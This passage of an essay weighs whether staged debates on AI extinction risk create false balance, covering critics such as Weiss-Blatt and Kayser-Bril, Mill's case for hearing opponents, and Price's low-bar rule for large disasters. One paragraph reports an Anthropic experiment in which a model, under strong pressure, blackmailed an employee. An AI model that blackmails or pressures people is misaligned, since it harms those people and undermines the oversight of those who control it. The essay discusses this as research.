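Roher's film includes interviews with people from the other camps, including Bender and her fellow ethics critics Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt objects that the film opens with the most frightening predictions, which Roher rarely challenges, and leaves out some interviewees' more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and Connor Leahy has called for a 20-year pause. The film presents Tristan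 Harris of the Center for Humane Technology as a moderate between the camps, but according to Weiss-Blatt, his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, for policy work and messaging on existential risk.

In Neil Levy's terms, an invitation is higher-order evidence in a speaker's favour, and Weiss-Blatt wants the host to pass on the evidence against the speaker as well. In an earlier Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she suggests that journalists ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the person's work. A debate moderator could easily read out the answers. To be fair, the moderator would have to do this for every speaker, including Yann LeCun, whose employer was developing AI at the time of the Munk Debate.

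Weiss-Blatt's own introductions fail this test. Readers of her film review would learn less about Yudkowsky from the fan fiction than from Freethink's description of him as a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to AI risk. More seriously, the review gives no measure of what experts think or what the evidence supports. Critics of climate coverage could compare newspapers with the reports of the IPCC, but Weiss-Blatt simply asserts that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, and her charge of false balance depends on that assertion.

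Weiss-Blatt is more convincing when she checks particular claims. In the film, an interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail an employee. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Tegmark told the same story on Sanders's panel, and Bender dismissed it as interactive fiction. Both objections are reasons not to call the blackmail spontaneous, but they are weaker as criticisms of the experiment, since an artificial test can still reveal what a system will do under pressure.

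Weiss-Blatt and the ethics critics disagree about AI's present harms. The journalist Karen Hao says in the film that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt calls this highly misleading, and notes that Hao had to correct a water-use figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) counts data centres among the real harms that extinction talk hides. Ethics critics who want stricter rules for AI companies would also find it hard to accept Weiss-Blatt's views on regulation. She insists that existing law already covers AI, and ends her review by warning that China is racing ahead while Western filmmakers give airtime to people who want to stop.

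Critics also tend to blame different people for the spread of extinction claims. Weiss-Blatt traces the claims to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew up around the forum LessWrong and aims to improve how people reason, and effective altruism, which tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. She names three wealthy backers, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. In her account, the idea began outside the companies and spread into them.

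Many present-harms critics say AI companies spread the extinction claim. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry itself imposed. But Maréchal also complains about effective altruists' money in congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

### From a seat on the stage to a law

Together, these critics make a four-step argument: the extinction claim lacks evidence, debates present it as one of two serious options, its advocates gain authority, and policy follows their views. The steps can be judged separately, and some are better supported than others.

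For the first step, the ethics critics attack the evidence that AI is becoming dangerously capable. Krueger argued on Sanders's panel that progress kept exceeding expectations. Hanna replied that such claims rest on benchmarks, citing SWE-bench, a coding test on which the best score rose from 2 percent in late 2023 to 93.9 percent. She doubted that the test measured ability at real work, and Bender added that the models might have seen the answers in training. Their caution about this one test was reasonable, but Hanna also scoffed at Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code. By the end of 2026, AI did write most of it.

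Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more careful version of the doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they report that when they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that lasts, AI will not soon be able to improve itself without human help, and many of the more alarming forecasts rely on the assumption that it will.

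Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, object more to the reasoning than to the data. They review the unstated assumptions behind existential risk from AI, and want researchers to shift their attention from the worst conceivable outcome to how people and institutions use AI. They argue that any bad future would have to grow out of those uses. That is a good reason to study present systems closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring the worst outcome. Nobody can have direct evidence of human extinction in advance, so requiring it would rule out every such warning, including sound ones.

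If the extinction claim lacks support, the second step is fairly well supported. But a debate with equal teams misleads its audience mainly when expert opinion is lopsided, so a critic who thinks the claim is baseless must also show that most experts agree with her. Maréchal says there is an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the claim, but she cites nothing to support this.

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), best illustrates the third step. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus defends Coxon against attacks on his character and thinks he is a useful witness to what people inside those companies believe. But he thinks some of what Coxon said was outside his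 expertise, and he complains that the media rarely separate what insiders believe from the question of whether humanity will survive.

Hanna says something similar about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both have great scientific credibility from their work on AI, which Sanders relied on. In her view, their alarm shows what people deep in AI research have come to think, but the people who evaluate actual harms are better guides to the danger. So besides raising a speaker's general standing, the platform can carry authority he earned on one question over to another. The same would be true of LeCun when he assures an audience that engineers and companies will stop if they cannot make AI safe.

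The evidence for the fourth step is mostly anecdotal. An article in Scientific American accuses corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender and Hanna point to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, where one of the nine meetings dealt entirely with the threat from AI and the other eight covered other subjects. Hanna also says that SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that was vetoed, took the "oxygen out of the room" and blocked work on discrimination, labour protections and copyright, but she does not name a proposal that failed because of it.

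Sanders does not fit this step of the argument well. A few weeks before his panel, he held a press conference on AI with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Maréchal attended and was impressed. She sees the later panel as a descent into "doomerism", but his interest in extinction had not stopped him from speaking about jobs. Whether such an interest usually does would have to be measured, since one senator's example cannot settle it.

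A critic who accepts all four steps has a reason to refuse invitations, as some scientists refuse to debate creationists. But there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI ethics critic declining an extinction debate for this reason, and several have taken part in discussions of the subject. Bender, Gebru and Raji appeared in *The AI Doc*. According to the AI Now Institute, its director Sarah Myers West and Émile Torres, a historian of ideas about extinction, contributed with Bengio to a programme on whether extinction warnings are valid or a distraction.

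Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes a looser complaint about absence, arguing that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It describes the left's priorities but gives no example of a declined invitation. Individual critics may accept invitations because otherwise nobody would mention the harms they care about.

### The side without a team

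A critic who accepts an invitation to debate extinction still has to answer a question someone else chose. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that people debating whether a future AI might eliminate humanity are not discussing the algorithm that dictates an Amazon warehouse worker's movements. Because the Munk organisers chose their speakers on a single question, Melanie Mitchell could raise present harms only as a member of the team denying the threat, beside a teammate from Meta who had no objection to the industry. No speaker was there to argue that the audience should be voting on surveillance or labour.

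AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, turned this into a general objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that debates about AI are polarised between people who see it as humanity's saviour and people who see it as an existential threat, and that both positions assume superintelligence is coming. A debate that starts from that assumption only asks how to align the superintelligence with human values, and citizens no longer get to ask what kinds of AI they want, who should develop them and under what limits.

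The position paper also explains why extinction can look like a neutral topic. Almost everybody agrees that it would be bad, so a debate about it seems to take no political side, whereas a debate about welfare algorithms or working conditions sets interests against one another. The mathematics used by longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, reinforces this impression. They multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of lives that would be lost, including future lives. Bender mocks one figure for the number of possible future people, 10⁵⁸. With that figure, even a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10⁵⁶ lives, which would outweigh any violation of anyone's rights today. Loi and colleagues reply that the probability is a guess, and that no number, however large, can outweigh a right.

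This is a strong objection to that calculation, but many risk proponents do not need the calculation. In the Munk Debate, Tegmark reportedly put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. At that level, the danger to the eight billion people alive today is enough to justify concern. To answer that argument, AlgorithmWatch would have to dispute the probability itself, as Mitchell did.

The organisation also says it takes long-term risks seriously and rejects only the outsized attention to superintelligence. Somebody with that view would have had trouble voting in Toronto, because voting yes would endorse the priority they oppose and voting no would imply there is nothing to worry about.

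Kapoor and colleagues describe a different side missing from the debate. They chart views of AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously she takes the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the pace of organisational change. Many AI company heads score high on power and low on bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

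Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast may promise that superintelligence will cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that drugs still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials, but ask whether institutions could make them faster without defeating the trials' purpose. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute a year earlier, laid the groundwork for this position. It objects that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI as something like a separate species.

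These proposals differ too much for one extra team to represent them all. AlgorithmWatch wants limits and accountability for systems already in use. Kapoor and colleagues worry that defending the status quo can become a goal in itself, and complain about resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. An organiser who added a third team for "present harms" would still leave out people who want institutions to change so that they can absorb AI, and any motion will exclude somebody. The objection is therefore best aimed at the choice of question. Organisers who schedule five debates on extinction and none on accountability have made a judgement about which matters more, even if each event is fair on its own terms.

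A broader debate topic can help with this problem. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* summarises a panel on dilemmas in AI ethics that included Whittaker and Tegmark. Whittaker was free to attack the premise, and argued that calling these problems "ethical" makes them an afterthought when the real concerns are business models and the concentration of power. Tegmark talked about AI girlfriends for children, and complained that companies can release them with virtually no oversight while drug makers must test their products for safety. He had spent the Munk Debate on the end of humanity because that was the motion.

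### Whether the industry gains from the fear

The ethics critics' most serious charge is that extinction claims serve the companies that make AI. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with tobacco firms. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to deal with evidence that smoking was harmful. They called for more research and held off regulation by insisting that the existing evidence was too weak. AI executives instead declare their own product extremely dangerous. Kayser-Bril thinks the result is the same, because a huge future danger makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of such powerful systems can control them.

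Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, and none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. A European Commission document from 2021 had listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

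The sequence fits his account but does not establish it. Von der Leyen could have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law, such as fear of falling behind the United States and China. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. Cigarette firms never asked governments to treat smoking as a danger on the level of nuclear war, and a company that asks this about its own product risks governments agreeing.

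The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. He distinguishes three alleged corporate motives: to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, and to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI. He calls all three allegations clearly false. Alexander has a stake in the matter, since Weiss-Blatt counts him among the leading rationalists, but his evidence is easy to check.

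He first points to experts with nothing to gain. In a 2024 survey that he cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio began warning about it the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. LeCun, the only one of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI who is not worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

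Alexander claims that independent experts are *just as* worried as those in the companies. His evidence doesn't quite show that, because he gives no comparable figure for company staff. But it does show that worry is common among people who aren't paid by AI companies, which is hard to explain as corporate marketing.

His other main argument is that Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, cannot have invented the fear of extinction to protect the company, because he discussed the risk years before founding it. In October 2013, Amodei talked about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a long recorded conversation with Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate.

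This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that Amodei is lying. It also fits Weiss-Blatt's account of ideas moving from LessWrong into the companies better than it fits Ball's. But a sincere belief can still be profitable, and the better versions of the charge do not depend on insincerity. Lennard does not speculate about what the executives believe, and argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid known harms regardless. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that there was a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. Loi and colleagues add that the fear does companies little harm, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it does not.

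That last argument was more persuasive when executives were only signing statements. In September 2026 they called for a slowdown, which would cost their companies money, and Lennard herself reports that AI shares fell in the days around those calls. Companies might still gain overall if the warnings delayed rules on discrimination or data centres by several years. To show this, a critic would have to find rules that lawmakers dropped or weakened because of the warnings, and compare the savings with the cost of the new safety rules.

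The charge also fits some platforms better than others. Company heads who warn of catastrophe at a summit and then help write the rules have an obvious opportunity to use those warnings to their advantage. At the Munk Debate, however, the only speaker who worked for a large AI company was LeCun, who argued that people should not worry.

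## The complaint that debates give dismissals of the risk undeserved standing

In April 2023, two months before he argued for the motion in Toronto, Max Tegmark compared the response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but lose out to lobbyists, celebrity gossip and people who deny the asteroid exists. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave a real asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the risk from AI that high, and says the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation".

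### How a draw could delay precaution

A debate between equal teams suggests that experts are evenly split on whether there is any danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent thinks it probably won't happen but still wants precautions, just as few people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Her view doesn't clearly fit either side of a yes-or-no debate. The audience hears two people call the danger serious and two call it negligible, and may conclude that nobody knows whether there is any danger. Companies can keep building while the question looks open, so the sceptics don't need to win the debate, in the same way that oil companies didn't need to prove that the planet wasn't warming.

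In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that climate denial caused "dangerous delays" in government action and that denial of AI risk could likewise hold back safeguards. He thinks AI might leave even less time to recover. If a system went from ordinary to superhuman ability very quickly, the climate equivalent would be temperatures rising 100 degrees in a week.

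Stuart Russell had complained about his own profession two years earlier, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. With so much at stake, he expected leading researchers to be weighing the risks, but he wrote that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". One argument he had heard was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He was more surprised by a report from the AI100 organisation, which said, without giving evidence, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

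Tegmark's survey figure supports the complaint about equal time less than it first appears. If half of researchers gave at least 10 percent, the other half gave less, and equal teams would represent them fairly on a motion that put the risk at 10 percent or more. Equal teams would misrepresent them on a different motion, such as whether the risk deserves any precautions, if most researchers in the lower half would also say yes. A researcher who answered 5 percent might well say yes, but one who answered zero would not.

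### Few objections to the staging itself

Tegmark wanted more public discussion of superintelligence, not fewer debates. He complained that most of the media avoided the subject, and wrote that the first step towards deflecting the asteroid was "starting a broad conversation". Russell, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, wanted "a public debate of the highest quality", and he debated Melanie Mitchell on a podcast in 2021.

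Risk proponents who commented on the Toronto debate mostly criticised their own side's performance. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* calls the event fair and professionally moderated. Karl von Wendt, who wrote it, worries that the debate "may have appeared balanced to outsiders" when, in his view, only one side was arguing from science. But he partly blames the speakers' choice of arguments, since Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio gave explanations that were hard for newcomers to follow, while Mitchell could remind people that they have always been afraid of new technology. He suggests pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, so that Bengio would look moderate. That might win votes, but it would not give the audience a more accurate picture of expert opinion.

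Other complaints were about the motion debated. *Munk Debate on AI* proposes debating instead whether to slow down AI research "for the sake of humanity", or whether researchers should release their most advanced models for anyone to use. Either motion would have made the speakers defend a course of action. On the original motion, Yann LeCun could call the risk negligible while also arguing that engineers should make AI safe step by step.

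Risk proponents had a good reason to welcome the debate, because in 2023 they were still trying to be heard. The Columbia Journalism Review observed that experts might not agree that AI was an existential threat, but that by debating it they seemed to make AI "an existential question". People who think a danger is being ignored benefit from a sold-out debate even if they lose the vote. People whose view is already established benefit less, which may be why the ethics critics have objected more strongly to the topic than risk proponents have to the presence of sceptics.

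The nearest thing to an objection in principle predates most of these events. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum (2018), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applies the false-balance argument to AI from the side of people concerned about the risk. He points out that journalists covered "both sides" of whether tobacco causes cancer even though one side was clearly wrong and had money at stake. He would steer the media towards open questions, such as how far governments should regulate AI and what values its makers should give it.

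Baum also repeats a warning that climate scientists should not debate professional deniers, who tend to be better debaters, especially on television. He says this could apply to superintelligence if the subject ever attracts a similar class of professional debaters. LeCun and Mitchell are both working scientists, so they do not fit that description. The warning would apply more strongly to debating a commentator who makes a living from arguing about AI, and both sides now have such people.

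### Money and the backlash

Tegmark cites the novelist Upton Sinclair, who observed that people are slow to understand a fact if their pay depends on not understanding it. LeCun worked for Meta when he spoke in Toronto, and von Wendt wonders whether his optimism was sincere or part of his job. Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu in 2016, when he compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy likens people in the industry to the tobacco representatives who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

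Academic posts do not necessarily remove the conflict of interest. Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023) predicts that technology companies will defend their investments with research by academics with corporate links. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Naomi Oreskes, a historian of industry campaigns against inconvenient science, discusses what those campaigns mean for AI. According to the episode notes, seeing experts battle in public makes it easy to doubt what once seemed certain. This would be a serious problem for staged debates if companies supplied the experts.

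In Toronto, however, the argument about salaries applied to only half of the sceptical team. Munk Debates listed Mitchell under the Santa Fe Institute, a research organisation with no AI product to sell. The argument also applies to many people on the other side. Tegmark says that most AI researchers, including those who work on safety and ethics, get money from technology companies or from philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology. Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if his field of AI safety flourished. Tegmark and Russell also offer more innocent explanations. Tegmark points out that people are bad at predicting exponential change and at fearing what they have never experienced. Russell mainly blames tribalism, the instinct of AI researchers to unite in defence of their field when they feel that outsiders are attacking it.

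A salary is a reason to trust someone's word less, but it does not refute their argument. David Krueger, in a comment on von Wendt's post, makes a better point about companies that does not depend on anyone's sincerity. He calls protection from extinction a common good. A company that spends money on it bears the whole cost while everyone, including its competitors, benefits, so economists would expect it to spend too little. This directly answers LeCun's assurance that engineers would stop if they could not make AI safe. Krueger also thought the risk side should have brought up Meta's record, including Facebook's role in the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

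Evidence about organised opposition to AI safety comes mainly from events in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that drew 173 million views, many accounts on Twitter began attacking people who warn about AI. To identify who was behind the attacks, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and pick out dozens of accounts, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine were in use before the resignation and spiked immediately after it.

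Johnston found that much of this activity came from an overlapping network of accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He names two industry-affiliated groups, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". So some powerful people and companies do promote dismissals of AI risk, and some of them would lose money if governments regulated AI.

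The tweets do not show that anybody coordinated them. Critics of AI safety had an obvious reason to post that month even if nobody asked them to, because Coxon's warning was in the news and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay calling for slower development. Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties. One of them, Jim Stewartson, is on the left and dismisses safety fears as industry hype, a position close to Kayser-Bril's view that AI companies profit from such fears.

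The evidence against the oil industry was stronger, because the plan leaked in 1998 set out its campaign in writing. Johnston relies on public posts and known affiliations, and the accounts he names belong mostly to investors, political operatives and commentators. His findings are a reason to ask who is paying a pundit on a television panel, but they are weak evidence about why researchers such as Mitchell doubt the risk.

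Johnston concedes that "a large number of well-funded groups" are also trying to spread the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Freethink credits three wealthy donors with the growth of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". If he is right, a debate organiser should disclose every speaker's interests, but has no reason to give the sceptics less time.

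### How far the climate comparison holds

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, gave an early version of the best reply to the climate comparison. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) had criticised his article playing down the danger from superintelligence. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but insisted that scientists must judge statements about AI risk on data.

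Climate scientists could measure rising temperatures and explain them with fairly simple physics, and the IPCC regularly assessed what they agreed on. The extinction claim, by contrast, is a forecast about systems that nobody has built. Yampolskiy accepts part of this objection. He reserves the word "denial" for people who see no risk in existing systems, and calls doubts about superintelligence "skepticism", because the evidence for that risk is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system for safety.

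Yampolskiy is less careful about consensus. He defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but the consensus he describes is mainly among AI safety researchers. People who already fear AI are more likely to enter that field, so their agreement is weak evidence that the fear is justified. He also says that AI safety began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He answers the objection that most of them are not worried by saying that they do not get to vote on facts. That is true, but it applies equally to a consensus on his own side. Baum is more candid, and wrote in 2018 that there was "rather little consensus" about superintelligence, even on whether it was possible.

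One way to defend the comparison is to say that the sceptics are experts in the wrong subject. Yampolskiy argues that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on its dangers. Baum compares most AI researchers to television weather forecasters, who specialised in short-term weather and were more sceptical about global warming than other earth scientists. Applied strictly, this standard would also have weakened the team that argued for the motion in Toronto, which included Bengio. In a comment on von Wendt's post, he said he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently begun writing on the subject.

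In the same comment, Bengio corrected von Wendt, who had reported Bengio's estimate of 10 to 50 percent as the chance of an existential catastrophe. The estimate was for the chance of superhuman AI, and Bengio had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands. Climate scientists rarely had to rely on anything so informal by the time critics accused newspapers of false balance over climate change.

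This reply has limits, because climate science also includes forecasts, and Baum notes that experts disagree about how severe the damage will be. A danger can also be large even if nobody can measure it. Russell asks whether people who discovered an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. They would not, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and check one another's figures, which nobody can do for superintelligence. But waiting for proof would be reckless if the chance of extinction is about 10 percent.

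This is a good argument for precaution, even without a consensus among experts. The charge of false balance does need a consensus, because equal time misrepresents experts only if they are not evenly divided. Risk proponents can therefore reasonably say that governments should act before the experts agree, but that argument does not prove that a sceptic is not entitled to equal time in a debate.

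The comparison works best for statements that anyone can check. Baum's example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects. A survey had found 45, including one at Pinker's university, Harvard. A moderator could correct a claim like that as firmly as a claim that the planet isn't warming. Whether people could control such an AI is harder to check, and for that question Yampolskiy suggests juries of scientists from outside the field, who would have less at stake in the answer. Economists and statisticians played a similar role in the blind test of contrarian climate claims, but they had data to examine.

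A further difference weakens the claim that dismissive speakers are what delays precaution. Oil companies cast doubt on the danger of their product, whereas several heads of AI companies have acknowledged the danger of theirs and kept building. Tegmark quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI describing the worst case as "lights-out for all of us", and explains that competition makes it hard for any company to pause alone. By February 2026 Russell was criticising the executives as well as the sceptics, warning that their race could risk human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Excluding LeCun from debates would not slow a company whose chief executive already agrees with Tegmark about the danger.

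## The case for holding the debates

Excluding a speaker from a debate also harms people who think he is wrong. The philosopher John Stuart Mill explained why in *On Liberty* (1859). His most familiar argument is that a silenced opinion may be true, and that whoever silences it assumes he cannot be mistaken. But Mill thought that a true opinion needs opponents as well. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He argued that people who never hear their view challenged forget the reasons for it, and eventually repeat the words without much idea of what they mean.

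### What an audience learns from an opponent

Suppose someone believes that AI could cause extinction because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say so. At the Toronto debate, she would have heard Yann LeCun argue that such AI can be controlled and Melanie Mitchell argue that it is far off. These objections need different answers, and until she hears both, she may not notice that her belief depends on two separate claims, that such AI is near and that it would be hard to control. Similarly, a listener who thinks the risk is science fiction has to say which step of the argument fails.

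Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believes them and will argue for them as hard as he can. People's own teachers are likely to give a weak version along with a rebuttal. His argument favours a debate over a lecture in which a risk proponent summarises what the sceptics think.

Mill made an exception to his case for hearing opposing views in mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to be said for the wrong side. He also expected more questions to be settled as knowledge grew, and he welcomed this, though he wanted teachers to find a substitute for the lost opposition. His argument therefore supports a classroom exercise on the cause of global warming, which is largely settled, better than a televised debate. It applies more strongly to debates on AI extinction, because forecasts about machines that nobody has built are much less settled.

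Mill opposed suppression by governments and by public opinion, and an organiser who doesn't invite LeCun has not suppressed him. Mill's argument gives audiences a reason to want an opponent, but it doesn't entitle any particular person to an invitation. He also admitted that open discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and expected the benefit to go to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". The experiments on climate and vaccines only partly test that hope, because Koehler and the other researchers measured what people believed about experts or vaccines, not how well they could explain the arguments. An audience could understand the arguments better after a debate and still misjudge how many experts accept them.

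Another doubt is whether debates affect what happens afterwards. In a debate broadcast by the BBC, Stephanie Hare defended open discussion as a "luxury" of liberal democracies, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned of an unconstrained race towards disaster. In *The Luxury of Discussion*, Isackson (2026) asks whether such a debate is open when AI companies have so much unaccountable financial power. Their money did not keep Soares off the air, but it may let them ignore what the audience concludes. That would weaken the case for debates as a way to influence decisions more than the case for them as a way to learn.

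### A low bar for large disasters

Organisers can't stage a debate about every view that most people reject. The philosopher Huw Price proposes a way to choose in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was defending his own field, but the rule is common elsewhere. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which treat many people for heart attacks they are not having because missing a real one is so much worse.

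His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, warned that the seals could fail in the cold. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management said afterwards that it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

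For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard, borrowed from airlines. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from a technology that threatens the species. Multiplying each of these chances by the number of lives at stake shows why he wants the bar so low:

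| Case | Lives at stake | Chance of disaster | Average deaths to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, managers' target | 7 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00007 |
| Shuttle, engineers' estimate | 7 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 |
| AI, at the airline rate | 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| AI, at the managers' target | 8 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| AI, at the engineers' estimate | 8 billion | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

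Even a very confident sceptic can put the risk well above the airline figure of 1 in 10 million. Someone might be 99 percent sure that AI poses no danger of extinction, but accept that the chance is 10 percent if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is then 1 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the airline figure. To reach 1 in 10 million, she would have to put the chance that she is wrong at one in a million. Price therefore places a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the concern aside, even when they are experts in AI. He compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm.

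The airline figure is less exact than it looks because it is a risk per flight, and Price does not say what would count as a flight for AI. A one in 10 million risk for each new AI model would be a different standard from the same risk for the whole future of AI.

The more serious objection is that the rule seems to admit any claim that is frightening enough. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a billion people. If you find that too unlikely to worry about, he can raise the number of victims until the expected deaths outweigh the loss of your wallet. By the same reasoning, a man who says that next year's physics experiment will destroy the planet could demand a place in a debate at Roy Thomson Hall. Price imagines NASA making a similar complaint, asking whether it should never launch.

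Price calls this a reasonable point and gives two answers. The first is that anyone applying the rule in practice has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. The man with the physics experiment fails this test if no physicist shares his fear. The second is that the people warning about AI give probabilities that are far from tiny. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites supports this, since many of them answered 10 percent or more.

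This rescues the rule, but an organiser still has to decide who counts as an expert, because the rule accepts a low probability only if fairly credible people vouch for it. The researchers' percentages are also judgements about something that has never happened. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who must choose have to work with rough estimates. He concedes, however, that those engineers were unusually clear experts, since they had designed the part that failed. No one can claim the same expertise about superintelligence, which has yet to be designed.

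If Price is right, the extinction claim deserves a hearing even if most experts reject it, provided that a credible minority does not. That answers critics who would exclude the claim simply because it isn't mainstream. Price's argument does not entitle the claim's advocates to half the seats on a panel, and it fits badly with the vote at the end of a staged debate, because people vote for the side they find more convincing. By Price's rule, people who found LeCun more convincing should still want precautions unless they thought the danger was close to zero. Price would rather have national academies and scientific journals remind both sides how risk management works.

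### Criticism that few scholars had tested

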